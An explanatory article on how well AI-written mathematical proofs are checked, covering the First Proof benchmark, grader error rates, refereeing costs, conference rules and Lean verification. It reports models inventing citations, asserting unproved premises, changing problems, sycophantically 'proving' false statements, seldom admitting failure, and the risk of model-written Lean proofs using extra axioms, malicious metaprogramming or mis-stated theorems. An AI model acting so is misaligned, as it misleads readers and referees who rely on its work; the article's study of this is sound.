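|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Lemmas attributed to a real group of mathematicians who never stated them | Looking up the source |
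| Unproved premise presented as known | A false claim that two probability measures are equivalent, introduced as "a fundamental result" | Noticing that the claim needs a proof |
| Altered problem | A random process built from the distribution that the problem forbade as an ingredient | Comparing the answer with the question |
| Steps that do not fit together | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no check that the pieces agree where they overlap | Looking for an argument that is absent |

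The second batch supplies more examples, including solution 4C, which invented a citation, and UCLA's solution to problem 4, which proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for. Solution 5C does not fit neatly under any one heading. It cited a real source, but its premise was false only because it overstated what that source had proved.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, had written for three of the first-batch problems. They confirmed no invented citations, but every proof depended on at least one premise that it did not justify. They also built a tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asked a language model whether each one hid a claim that needed proof. The tool found an unjustified premise in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, no phrase marked the gap because Gemini had applied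 a real theorem or a valid manipulation, without comment, in a setting where it did not hold.

The researchers suspect that stronger models make this harder-to-notice kind of error more often, because they know more real theorems to misapply. Solution 5C is consistent with that, but eight proofs from one weak model can't establish a trend, and the researchers judged correctness only by their own reading of the proofs.

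A model may also try to prove a false statement. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what its user says. It uses theorems from 2025 mathematics competitions, which a language model rewrote into plausible false versions that an expert then verified. According to Koren, the strongest of the models tested, all of them now old, still "proved" false statements about 29 per cent of the time, and the remedies tried reduced the problem without eliminating it. The wording in First Proof did not push models towards a false answer, but Princeton's system still answered two yes-or-no questions wrongly and then tried to prove its answers.

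### When the checker is wrong

Referees can also report errors that are not there. An early audit of some of OpenAI's proofs reported that a condition in an argument about quantum parallel repetition was reversed. The condition is that an average probability of failure exceeds a threshold δ, where failure is written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about success.

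The revised version of *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) covers 18 documents on individual chapters and records no confirmed substantive error in a principal result, although one reviewer could not consider some of the analysis in one chapter fully checked. Reviewers withdrew a criticism of another chapter after someone inspected the typeset page, so a checker who works from extracted text, or gives it to a language model, may be judging a different formula from the one in the proof.

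First Proof's second batch had some protection against such mistakes, because at least two people read each solution and the editors compared their reports. All the referees could still have missed the same error, so "essentially flawless" means only that two or three specialists found nothing wrong with the mathematics.

### The systems of October 2026

By October, newer models had overtaken all four systems from June. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems, and about thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which later used the same problems, reports that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The table shows the totals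 it gives.

| System | Correct solutions out of 10 problems |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3, with 5 problems unanswered |
| Humanize | 0 |

In June, ProofCouncil had solved six problems and OpenAI's model at the time had solved five. Every problem in the October batch had a correct solution from at least one system. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems unanswered, so the referees had fewer solutions to check. But two of the five solutions it submitted were incorrect, so the fact that it submitted a solution was not a reliable sign that the solution was right.

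Writing and citation improved less than correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Correctness scores do not record where in a proof the fault lies, so they do not show whether the hardest step still gets the least detail.

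Two days before the October referees met, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which the three writers consider normal for research at this level. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean. The rest had prose proofs, which could still contain faults that no one had noticed in four days of reading.

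## How often do expert graders miss errors in AI-written proofs?

First Proof's referees recorded the errors they found, but nobody knows how many they missed. One way to estimate this is to have two experts grade the same proofs and see how often they disagree. The largest project to do so is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. About 84 per cent of the problems were at school level, and the rest came from university contests.

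### How the judges worked

The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. Each judge saw the problem, any official solution, and a proof without the name of the model that wrote it. Judges marked each proof correct or incorrect with a short justification, and flagged fewer than 3 per cent as uncertain. They could decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted, so the results don't cover the proofs they found hardest to read.

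A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five of the seven points in normal olympiad marking. Judges could forgive a small calculation error or a missing case that was easy to prove, but they were stricter about gaps than a journal would be. The prompt had told the models not to skip steps. If a model called a step trivial and the reason was not immediately obvious, judges were to assume the model could not prove it. They also had to reject a proof that cited a theorem they could not quickly find online.

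After the first several hundred proofs, the organisers began giving the judges a summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible problems, with the most serious first. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote both, but the judges were not shown a verdict from it. They said that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges had started to follow the model, and found that they agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often after the change as before. This comparison doesn't show whether judges became less likely to notice problems that were not on the list. o4-mini had also written about a third of the proofs, and it was worse at judging its own proofs than those of other models.

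Some of the errors were easy to miss. In one proof, DeepSeek R1 showed that a quantity *X* is at least 3 − *S*/3 and that *S* is at least 3, and concluded that *X* is at least 2. But a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller, so these two facts don't rule out *X* being less than 2. The conclusion happens to be true, so trying examples would not have exposed the mistake. The judges also got little warning from the models' solutions. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models stated only 114 times that they had not solved the problem, and 109 of those statements came from one model, o3.

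### From agreement to an error rate

Two judges graded about 10 per cent of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of these, which leaves roughly 50 disagreements among 500 proofs. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had missed an error, an oversight that clearer instructions could not have prevented.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a judge gives the wrong verdict, and suppose that judges make mistakes independently. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)², or if both are wrong, which has probability *p*². So

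0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*².

Multiplying out gives 2*p*² − 2*p* + 0.096 = 0. The smaller solution is *p* = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 0.05. (The other is 0.95, which would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.)

This equation assumes that a judge is as likely to reject a correct proof as to accept an incorrect one. The coordinator's review suggests otherwise, since most disagreements came from missed errors, which can occur only in incorrect proofs. The calculations that follow use the published figures but are not in the paper.

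Suppose that two judges each read 1,000 proofs, of which 430 are correct, to match the 43 per cent that judges labelled correct in the whole corpus. Suppose also that judges never reject a correct proof. The 96 disagreements must then all involve the 570 incorrect proofs. If each judge misses the error in an incorrect proof with probability *m*, the probability that exactly one of them misses it is 2*m*(1 − *m*), so

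570 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 96,

which gives *m* ≈ 0.093. Each judge therefore accepts about 53 of the 570 incorrect proofs along with the 430 correct ones, and about 11 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong.

Both figures are approximate. The agreement rate has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, so the share of incorrect proofs that a judge accepts could be from 7 to 12 per cent, and the share of accepted proofs that are wrong from 8 to 14 per cent. The 43 per cent also includes proofs that judges accepted by mistake. Correcting for this changes the two estimates to about 8 and 12 per cent respectively. Judges probably rejected some correct proofs too, which would lower both estimates.

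### Errors that both judges miss

The assumption of independence matters more. In the calculation above, both judges miss the error in only about 5 of the 570 incorrect proofs. We can't confirm that number from the agreement rate, because the judges' verdicts match when both miss an error, just as they do when both are correct.

If instead 30 of the 570 incorrect proofs contain a flaw that no judge would notice, the 96 disagreements come from the other 540, and each judge accepts about 83 incorrect proofs. The table compares the three sets of assumptions, all of which produce the same 90.4 per cent agreement.

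| Assumption | Incorrect proofs that a judge accepts | Accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges err equally often on correct and incorrect proofs | 5% | 7% |
| Judges err only by missing errors, independently | 9% | 11% |
| As above, but 30 of the 570 incorrect proofs fool every judge | 15% | 16% |

The figure of 30 is invented, but judges probably do miss some of the same errors. Subtle errors are harder for everyone to find. For example, mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed map-colouring argument for eleven years. The judges also had similar training, and two judges reading the same proof may have seen the same list of possible problems, which could have distracted both from an error that was not on it.

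Some evidence suggests that graders can agree closely without being right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in correct olympiad solutions so that each would deserve a chosen score from 0 to 7. Two experts then graded a sample of 50. Their scores were never more than one point apart, but in about 17 per cent of cases the experts' grade was at least two points away from the intended one. In those cases, both experts may have missed a planted error, or the model may have damaged the proof more or less than intended.

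### Other measurements of agreement

Graders agree less often when they have to give a score rather than just a verdict. Ospanov and colleagues also planted errors by hand in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same score in 58 per cent of cases and scores within one point of each other in 85 per cent.

In Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *When LLMs Help*, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants separately graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. They agreed on solution quality in 87 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 100 per cent on the second part to 70 per cent on the fourth. Disagreements often arose because one grader had missed an error, as in the Open Proof Corpus. People wrote these proofs, so graders miss errors in human-written work too.

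In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced teachers graded five models' proofs for 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, with a reference solution beside each proof. Their agreement was measured with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, depending on the pair of graders and the prompt given to the models. For the olympiad judges in the Open Proof Corpus, kappa would be about 0.80 if both judges accept 43 per cent of proofs. Most pairs of graders in GTBench therefore agreed less than the olympiad judges did, although each comparison covered only 55 answers.

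Length may have been part of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,976 words per answer with an ordinary prompt and 7,611 when asked to reason step by step, while GPT-5 averaged 243 and 310. The graders had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers. However, the step-by-step prompt did not consistently reduce agreement between graders. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.77 to 0.48 for one pair but rose from 0.69 to 0.83 for another.

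*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures closest to research mathematics. The mathematician who contributed a problem normally grades the models' answers to it, but for 18 of the problems, other mathematicians graded them as well. Graders gave the same score on a scale from 0 to 3 in 56 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.40. They agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67 per cent of the time on whether the argument contained faulty logic, which is the judgement that matters when a referee already expects the theorem to be true.

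Some of these disagreements arose not from missed errors but because the additional graders rejected a solution without knowing that a result it cited existed and applied. Gaps in a grader's knowledge can therefore lead them to reject a correct research proof as well as accept a flawed one, and the method used above to estimate missed errors would not work here. Schmitt and colleagues also found that different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, as happened with problem 3 in First Proof.

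### Regrading accepted proofs

Some projects resolve disagreements between graders. For *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers, and the researchers then reviewed every disagreement and agreed on a single grade. This corrects errors that one grader missed, but nobody looks again at an answer if both graders made the same mistake. Finding those cases requires rechecking proofs that graders have already accepted.

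In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models search for errors in solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad-level solutions with human grades. The researchers then read some of the proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected. The table shows what they concluded about the models' objections.

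| Model that rejected the proof | Proofs reviewed | Critical error missed by graders | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A critical error was one that affected the correctness of the whole proof, or a skipped step that was hard to fill. The researchers reviewed only proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected, so the error rate of one half does not apply to all the proofs that graders accepted. GPT-5-mini rejected about 15 per cent of the proofs with full marks. If half of those rejections were justified, as in the 20 that the researchers reviewed, then between 7 and 8 per cent of the proofs with full marks contained a critical error. This is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly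 be anywhere from 4 to 11 per cent, and any errors that the model also missed would raise it.

This is close to the estimates for the Open Proof Corpus, although the two projects used different problems and different standards for accepting a proof. The main weakness is that Huang and colleagues reviewed objections raised by their own method, which looks better if the original grades were wrong. They conclude that the benchmark's grades are no longer reliable enough to test strong models. They don't provide corrected scores for the models that wrote the proofs, which would presumably be lower.

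### How fully journal referees check

Journal referees have far more time per proof, but they do not check everything either. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referees' reports. Most papers had a single referee, who typically spent eight to ten hours, though some papers took weeks. Editors said that referees closely check the steps where they expect the main difficulty and skip what seems plausible, so they rarely read a paper line by line. One referee of a 34-page paper found the first part excellent and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

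Referees also consider who wrote the paper. They may check less carefully if the author has a good record in the field, and more carefully if the author is unknown or has published errors before. A referee who doesn't know which model wrote a proof, or how reliable that model is on similar problems, cannot adjust in this way.

Editors told Greiffenhagen that referees seldom find an outright mistake. More often they find a step they can't follow, and the author either explains it or discovers that it doesn't work. Other mathematicians or the authors themselves find most serious errors later, when they try to use the result. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove had earlier surveyed 13 editors, and only about half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

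This evidence shows that journal refereeing, the traditional check on human-written proofs, has always missed some errors. It doesn't give an error rate to compare with the olympiad judges' rate, because journals rarely ask two referees to check the same proof independently.

### From olympiad problems to research

Olympiad judges have several advantages over research referees. They know the problem has a solution, and often have one in front of them. The proofs use mathematics that any former contestant knows, whereas one editor Greiffenhagen interviewed said that perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details of some research papers. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus could also reject a proof for citing an obscure theorem, so they never had to decide whether a specialised paper proved what a model claimed. In First Proof's second batch, many of the failed proofs depended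 on claims about what specialised papers had proved.

On the other hand, the olympiad judges worked quickly. Thirteen people produced about 5,600 verdicts in four weeks, or roughly 15 a day each if they worked every day. A specialist who spends a whole day on one proof may well find errors that these judges would have missed. The olympiad figures could therefore be too high or too low for research proofs, and the low agreement in IMProofBench is a reason not to assume they are about right.

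Even if graders always miss errors at the same rate, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on what fraction of the proofs they receive is correct. Suppose a grader accepts 9 per cent of incorrect proofs and never rejects a correct one. If 90 of 100 proofs are correct, the grader accepts about one incorrect proof, which is about 1 per cent of all accepted proofs. If only 20 are correct, the grader accepts about seven incorrect proofs, which is more than a quarter of all accepted proofs. Stronger models could make accepted proofs more reliable on routine problems, but on problems at the limit of a model's ability, where most of its attempts fail, an accepted proof is much more likely to be wrong.

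## How much does checking cost compared with generating?

The olympiad judges checked about 15 proofs a day, and a specialist with a whole day for one proof might have missed fewer errors. The time available to check each proof depends on how many others are waiting, and that number depends on how cheaply people can produce proofs. By June 2026, a model could write an attempt at a research problem for about $12.

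### Easier to check than to find

Mathematicians often say that a proof is easier to check than to find, and for formal proofs this is true. If each line cites the earlier lines it uses, a computer can check a 1,000-line proof with about 1,000 small comparisons, and a proof twice as long takes about twice the work. The work of finding a proof has no such limit. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of ordinary logic, whether it has a proof.

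The saying is only roughly true for prose proofs, because the reader has to fill each gap by finding a small proof. Suppose a reader can confirm 195 steps of a 200-step proof in a minute each, but needs four hours for each of the other five. The whole check takes about 23 hours, and the reader spends 20 of them finding arguments the author left out. In an extreme case, the reader has to supply the whole argument. For example, a referee who tried to prove the theorem ChatGPT invented for solution 4C would have had to solve the whole problem.

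A gap that can't be filled can also take longer to check than one that can. A reader who fails to fill a gap doesn't know whether they have missed an idea or no valid argument exists, so they have to decide when to stop trying.

### What First Proof spent

Abouzaid and colleagues published the cost of running each system on the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. Nearly all of it was for *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

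| System | Total cost | Solutions | Passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 9 | 6 | $531 |
| UCLA | $4,799 | 10 | 5 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 10 | 5 | $23 |
| Princeton | $1,014 | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

The Princeton figure is an estimate from list prices. ChatGPT cost between $8 and $16 on every problem, whether or not its solution was right. The harnesses' costs varied more. ProofCouncil cost $36 on problem 9, which it solved, and $951 on problem 4, where no system made substantial progress.

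Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 solutions, spending at most 60 referee-days there, or about 1.5 per solution. Each solution had two or three referees, so a single report took half to three-quarters of a day on average. Grading continued until 8 June, three days after the meeting ended, so the true average may be higher. The referees were experts suggested by the problems' authors, and the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. Most people with a proof to check can't assemble such a group.

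The referees received modest research funding, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not give the amount. At 1.5 days per solution, checking one of ChatGPT's solutions costs more than generating it if the referee is paid $8 a day or more. For UCLA's solutions, which cost the most to generate, the threshold is about $310 a day.

Checking a proof still takes much less work than a person needs to find one. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who set problem 6, estimate that their proof took both of them four to five months of serious effort. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem cost $11 and earned the top grade. The old saying depended on the writer of a proof having done more work than the checker, which is no longer true when a model does the writing.

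The cost per pass in the table also understates what a user would pay, because referees had to read every solution to find the correct ones. At 1.5 referee-days each, ChatGPT's ten solutions took about 15 referee-days to check and yielded five usable proofs, or three days per proof. ProofCouncil's took about 2.3 days per proof because fewer of its solutions were wrong. Spending more on generation can therefore save referees' time, but it doesn't always, since UCLA's system cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT for the same number of passes. Ten problems are also too few to say how much time it saves.

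### Checking only some of the steps

A checker who can't read every step of a proof might read a sample. If one step in a 200-step proof is wrong, checking 20 steps at random gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance requires checking 190 steps, almost the whole proof. These figures hold only if the checker always recognises the fault on reaching it. If that happens only nine times in ten, even reading all 200 steps gives a 90 per cent chance.

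Sampling works much better when errors are common. If ten of the 200 steps are broken, a random sample of 20 has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 51 is enough for a 95 per cent chance. Random checks can expose a careless proof, but they rarely catch a single fatal error in a careful one.

The journal editors told Greiffenhagen that referees concentrate on the places where they expect the main difficulty. If an expert referee can pick 20 steps that include the broken one 80 per cent of the time, reading those steps is eight times as likely to find the error as reading 20 steps chosen at random.

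How well this works depends on how the expert judges risk. The AI solutions in First Proof often gave little explanation of the crucial claim. With solutions like these, a reader who judges a step's risk by how much the author wrote about it will leave the broken step out of the 20, and may do worse than someone choosing at random.

Knowledge of the problem is a safer guide to where the difficulty lies. Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set problem 8, wrote down which part they expected to be hardest. They gave an advanced AI system a 60 to 70 per cent chance of finding the right answer and constructing the required map, but only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of clearly and correctly verifying that the map works. A referee with that forecast would know to read the verification first, even if it took up little of the solution. For an open problem, there is no finished proof on which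 to base such a forecast. Specialists may know where earlier attempts failed, but a new method can be difficult in different places.

### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put online 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

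At First Proof's rate of 1.5 referee-days per solution, 722 manuscripts would need about 1,100 referee-days, or five years of one person's full-time work. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because First Proof's solutions were limited to 12 pages and these manuscripts could be longer. It also assumes that any referee can check any manuscript, but a specialist in one field usually can't referee a paper in another.

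Manuscripts that come with a formal proof need less human checking. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, states that 300 of the 719 manuscripts have formalised main results. The other 419 would need nearly 650 referee-days at the same rate. OpenAI withdrew three papers within two days because of a sign error. Such an error is relatively easy to recognise once somebody looks at the right line, so the quick correction is little evidence of how long subtler faults will last.

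Readers could check a random sample to learn how reliable the batch is. If 50 of the 372 results were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. This would help someone decide how far to trust the batch, but anyone who wants to build on a particular theorem still has to check its proof.

OpenAI published the results without waiting for people to verify or understand them. It did so on the advice of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Nature*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported the decision, arguing that people waste resources when they keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. His argument is strong if the proof is correct, but if it contains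 an unnoticed error, early release may lead researchers to abandon a problem that is still open.

### Conferences and journals

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. It adopted the rules, and the STOC website lists 1,665 papers. Each of the committee's 99 members would have about 17 papers even if only one member handled each paper.

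Submissions also rose at other computer science conferences, by 50 per cent at one theory conference and 66 per cent at another, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at a large machine-learning conference. AI is probably not the only reason for the increase. The STOC committee's explanation is that AI lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area.

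The committee's rules make submitting more expensive for authors:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and every submission is public.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the paper, and may not use an AI-generated presenter.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A reviewer can then decide in half an hour on a paper that might take days to check, but some correct papers by poor speakers will be rejected.

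In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow welcomes the video requirement because it adds work for people who generate papers from a few prompts, but he worries that it will hurt authors who are not native English speakers. The five-paper limit could also hurt students whose supervisor has already reached it.

Journals face a similar problem, though there is less data on it. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that editors were already complaining of a flood of plausible AI-generated papers with errors that mathematicians find hard to spot. The article was about the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2 June 2026 statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it, according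 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The declaration warns that unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from proofs are putting increasing pressure on the review system. The warning also covers formal proofs, because their statements can be mistranslated. Scientific American describes extra scrutiny of AI-written proofs as one response. That would catch more errors but take more of experts' already limited time.

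### Who pays

A company that generates a proof pays for the computing and may gain publicity from the result. The people who check it are mostly academics, and journals do not usually pay them for refereeing. The advisory group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that using mathematical results to promote models inflicts "substantial negative externalities" on mathematicians, meaning burdens that fall on people who did not cause them. The mathematician David Bessis asked The Philadelphia Inquirer what incentives people have "to sort out the mess."

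The advisory group wants AI companies to take on more of the work. Before releasing a proof that nobody understands, a company should search the literature for related ideas and have a model rewrite the proof in ordinary mathematical style. It should formalise the proof as far as possible and publish the prompts and the estimated computing cost. The group also asks companies to pay for the human work of understanding the results, through existing nonprofit institutions that would decide how to spend the money.

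Companies should also say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, because an accepted proof is less likely to be right when most of a model's attempts are wrong. OpenAI gave the total of about 4,000 problems in October, but it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It has promised to fund workshops and conferences, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* commits it to better citations and exposition in future releases. Unrestricted donations from AI companies already help to fund First Proof's referees.

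Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes letting anyone check AI-generated proofs on a public website, where mathematicians can find gaps, repair them or certify that the proofs look correct. A shared record could stop people from generating or checking the same argument separately. Trombetti expects that understanding and repairing one such proof may take a mathematician several days, and he has posted some AI-generated papers on group theory without checking every detail himself. The site makes it easier to find proofs that need checking, but somebody still has to care enough about each result to spend those days on it.

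Credit might give mathematicians a reason to do the checking. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended that departments recognise work such as turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics in hiring and promotion. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that many of its proposed changes may temporarily add to faculty's workload. It also says authors are responsible for their claims even if software has checked them. An author who takes that seriously has to do much of the checking before a referee sees the paper, as human authors traditionally did.

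Most of these proposals move the work of careful reading from one group to another, but AI may also reduce it. Fortnow writes that recent models have become much better at checking proofs if people prompt them correctly, which would free committee members to judge a paper's quality. STOC lets its reviewers use models this way if they still evaluate the work themselves. If a model can check a proof with about as little work as it takes to write one, a referee could run the check before opening the paper. But authors could run the same check and revise until the paper passes, so the errors that still reached a referee would mostly be ones the model misses.

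## Can software take over the checking?

Two kinds of program can check a proof. A proof assistant such as Lean checks formal proofs by fixed rules. Its result can be close to certain, but it covers only the statement someone has written in the assistant's language. A language model can assess a proof written in ordinary prose, but like a referee, it is sometimes wrong.

### What the kernel checks

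Someone who uses Lean writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. The proof usually consists of short commands, such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into a formal proof that spells out every inference. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each inference against its rules. Mistakes in the rest of Lean do no harm as long as the kernel catches any faulty inferences that result. The kernel rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so nobody has to trust the proof's source. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that this suits language models, which are good at proposing plausible proofs.

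Models have also made formal proofs much less work to write. *FLT* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Lean blog Xena, reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's last theorem. Buzzard had been working on a formal proof of the theorem himself.

### What a person still has to check

In February 2026, just before First Proof's organisers released their own solutions, Tao posted a warning about Lean certificates. Lean can give extremely high confidence in a proof if people use it correctly. But if a model wrote the code and no Lean expert supervised it, the certificate may be worthless for one of these reasons:

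- The proof adds axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
- The proof relies on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that interferes with how Lean processes the file.
- The formal statement differs subtly from the intended one, so the proof succeeds on a technicality. The risk is greater if a model also wrote the statement.

Extra axioms are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. The list would reveal, for example, that someone had declared the theorem itself as an axiom and then "proved" it in one line. To guard against malicious code, a checker can export the finished proof to a plain file and run a kernel on that file.

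A mistranslated statement produces no such warning. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives less than zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The hypothesis *a* − *b* = 0 therefore means only that *a* is no larger than *b*, but a reader may take it to mean that *a* and *b* are equal.

Careful projects can also leave a difference between the formal and informal statements. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, give an example from Flyspeck, the formal proof that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. The formal theorem says that the density within a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *c* may depend on the packing. The intended statement has a single *c* for all packings. A similar hidden dependence caused the error in the false proof about continuous functions. In Flyspeck it does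 little harm, because *c*/*r* still shrinks to 0 for any one packing as *r* grows, but the kernel can't check whether such a difference matters.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's estimate that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main result, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it does.

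The estimate comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard suggests four tests for such claims. The Lean statement has to mean the same as the one in the paper, the files have to compile, the theorem they prove has to be that Lean statement, and the proof must not depend on a kernel bug. In November he noted that nobody had yet systematically put OpenAI's release through these tests.

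Software can do most of the checking, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. This may take very little reading. Kallel and El Louadi counted 20.6 megabytes of proof and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. However, the statements use 218 definitions written specially for the release, instead of definitions from *Mathlib*, Lean's expert-vetted shared library. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", so no human specialist had checked those definitions for it.

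One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about when an algebra built from a group determines the group. A suitable specialist could read the counterexample's 223-line Lean statement in an afternoon. But comparing its 22 local definitions with the standard ones could take days, and few people know both the field and Lean well enough to do it.

A critic claimed that the groups in this counterexample lack a property that the conjecture requires, though others found an apparent error in the criticism. Kallel and El Louadi treat the case as a dispute that a certificate failed to settle. But they also report that the formal statement includes the property, defined in the standard way, so the kernel has already confirmed that the groups have it, and only the other definitions can reasonably be doubted.

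### Objections to formal checking

Computer scientists argued about formal checking long before language models could write proofs. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read, doubt, simplify and use it. They said formal verifications of programs never go through this process because they are too long and tedious to read. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) extend the argument to OpenAI's October release and raise objections about specification, regress and utility.

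**Specification.** DeMillo and Lipton warn that a model can make a mistake in its Lean definitions and then give a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Euler made a similar mistake with his formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. He took it for granted that a solid has no holes or internal cavities. *V* − *E* + *F* is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity, and mathematicians took about another hundred years to agree on a definition that excludes such solids.

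No program can guarantee that a formal statement captures the informal question. Kallel and El Louadi, building on a 1988 argument by the philosopher James Fetzer, explain that a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. Someone must therefore judge whether at least one formal version matches the original question.

People can still test definitions before they rely on them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends both careful review and *fuzzing*, or trying many automatically generated inputs. Anyone who tried a formal version of Euler's formula on a picture frame would see the problem at once. Once experts have vetted a definition in a shared library, every later theorem can use it.

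If software checks a proof, something has to check the software. A Lean user relies on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's code isn't enough to trust the program, since a compiler can add something harmful.

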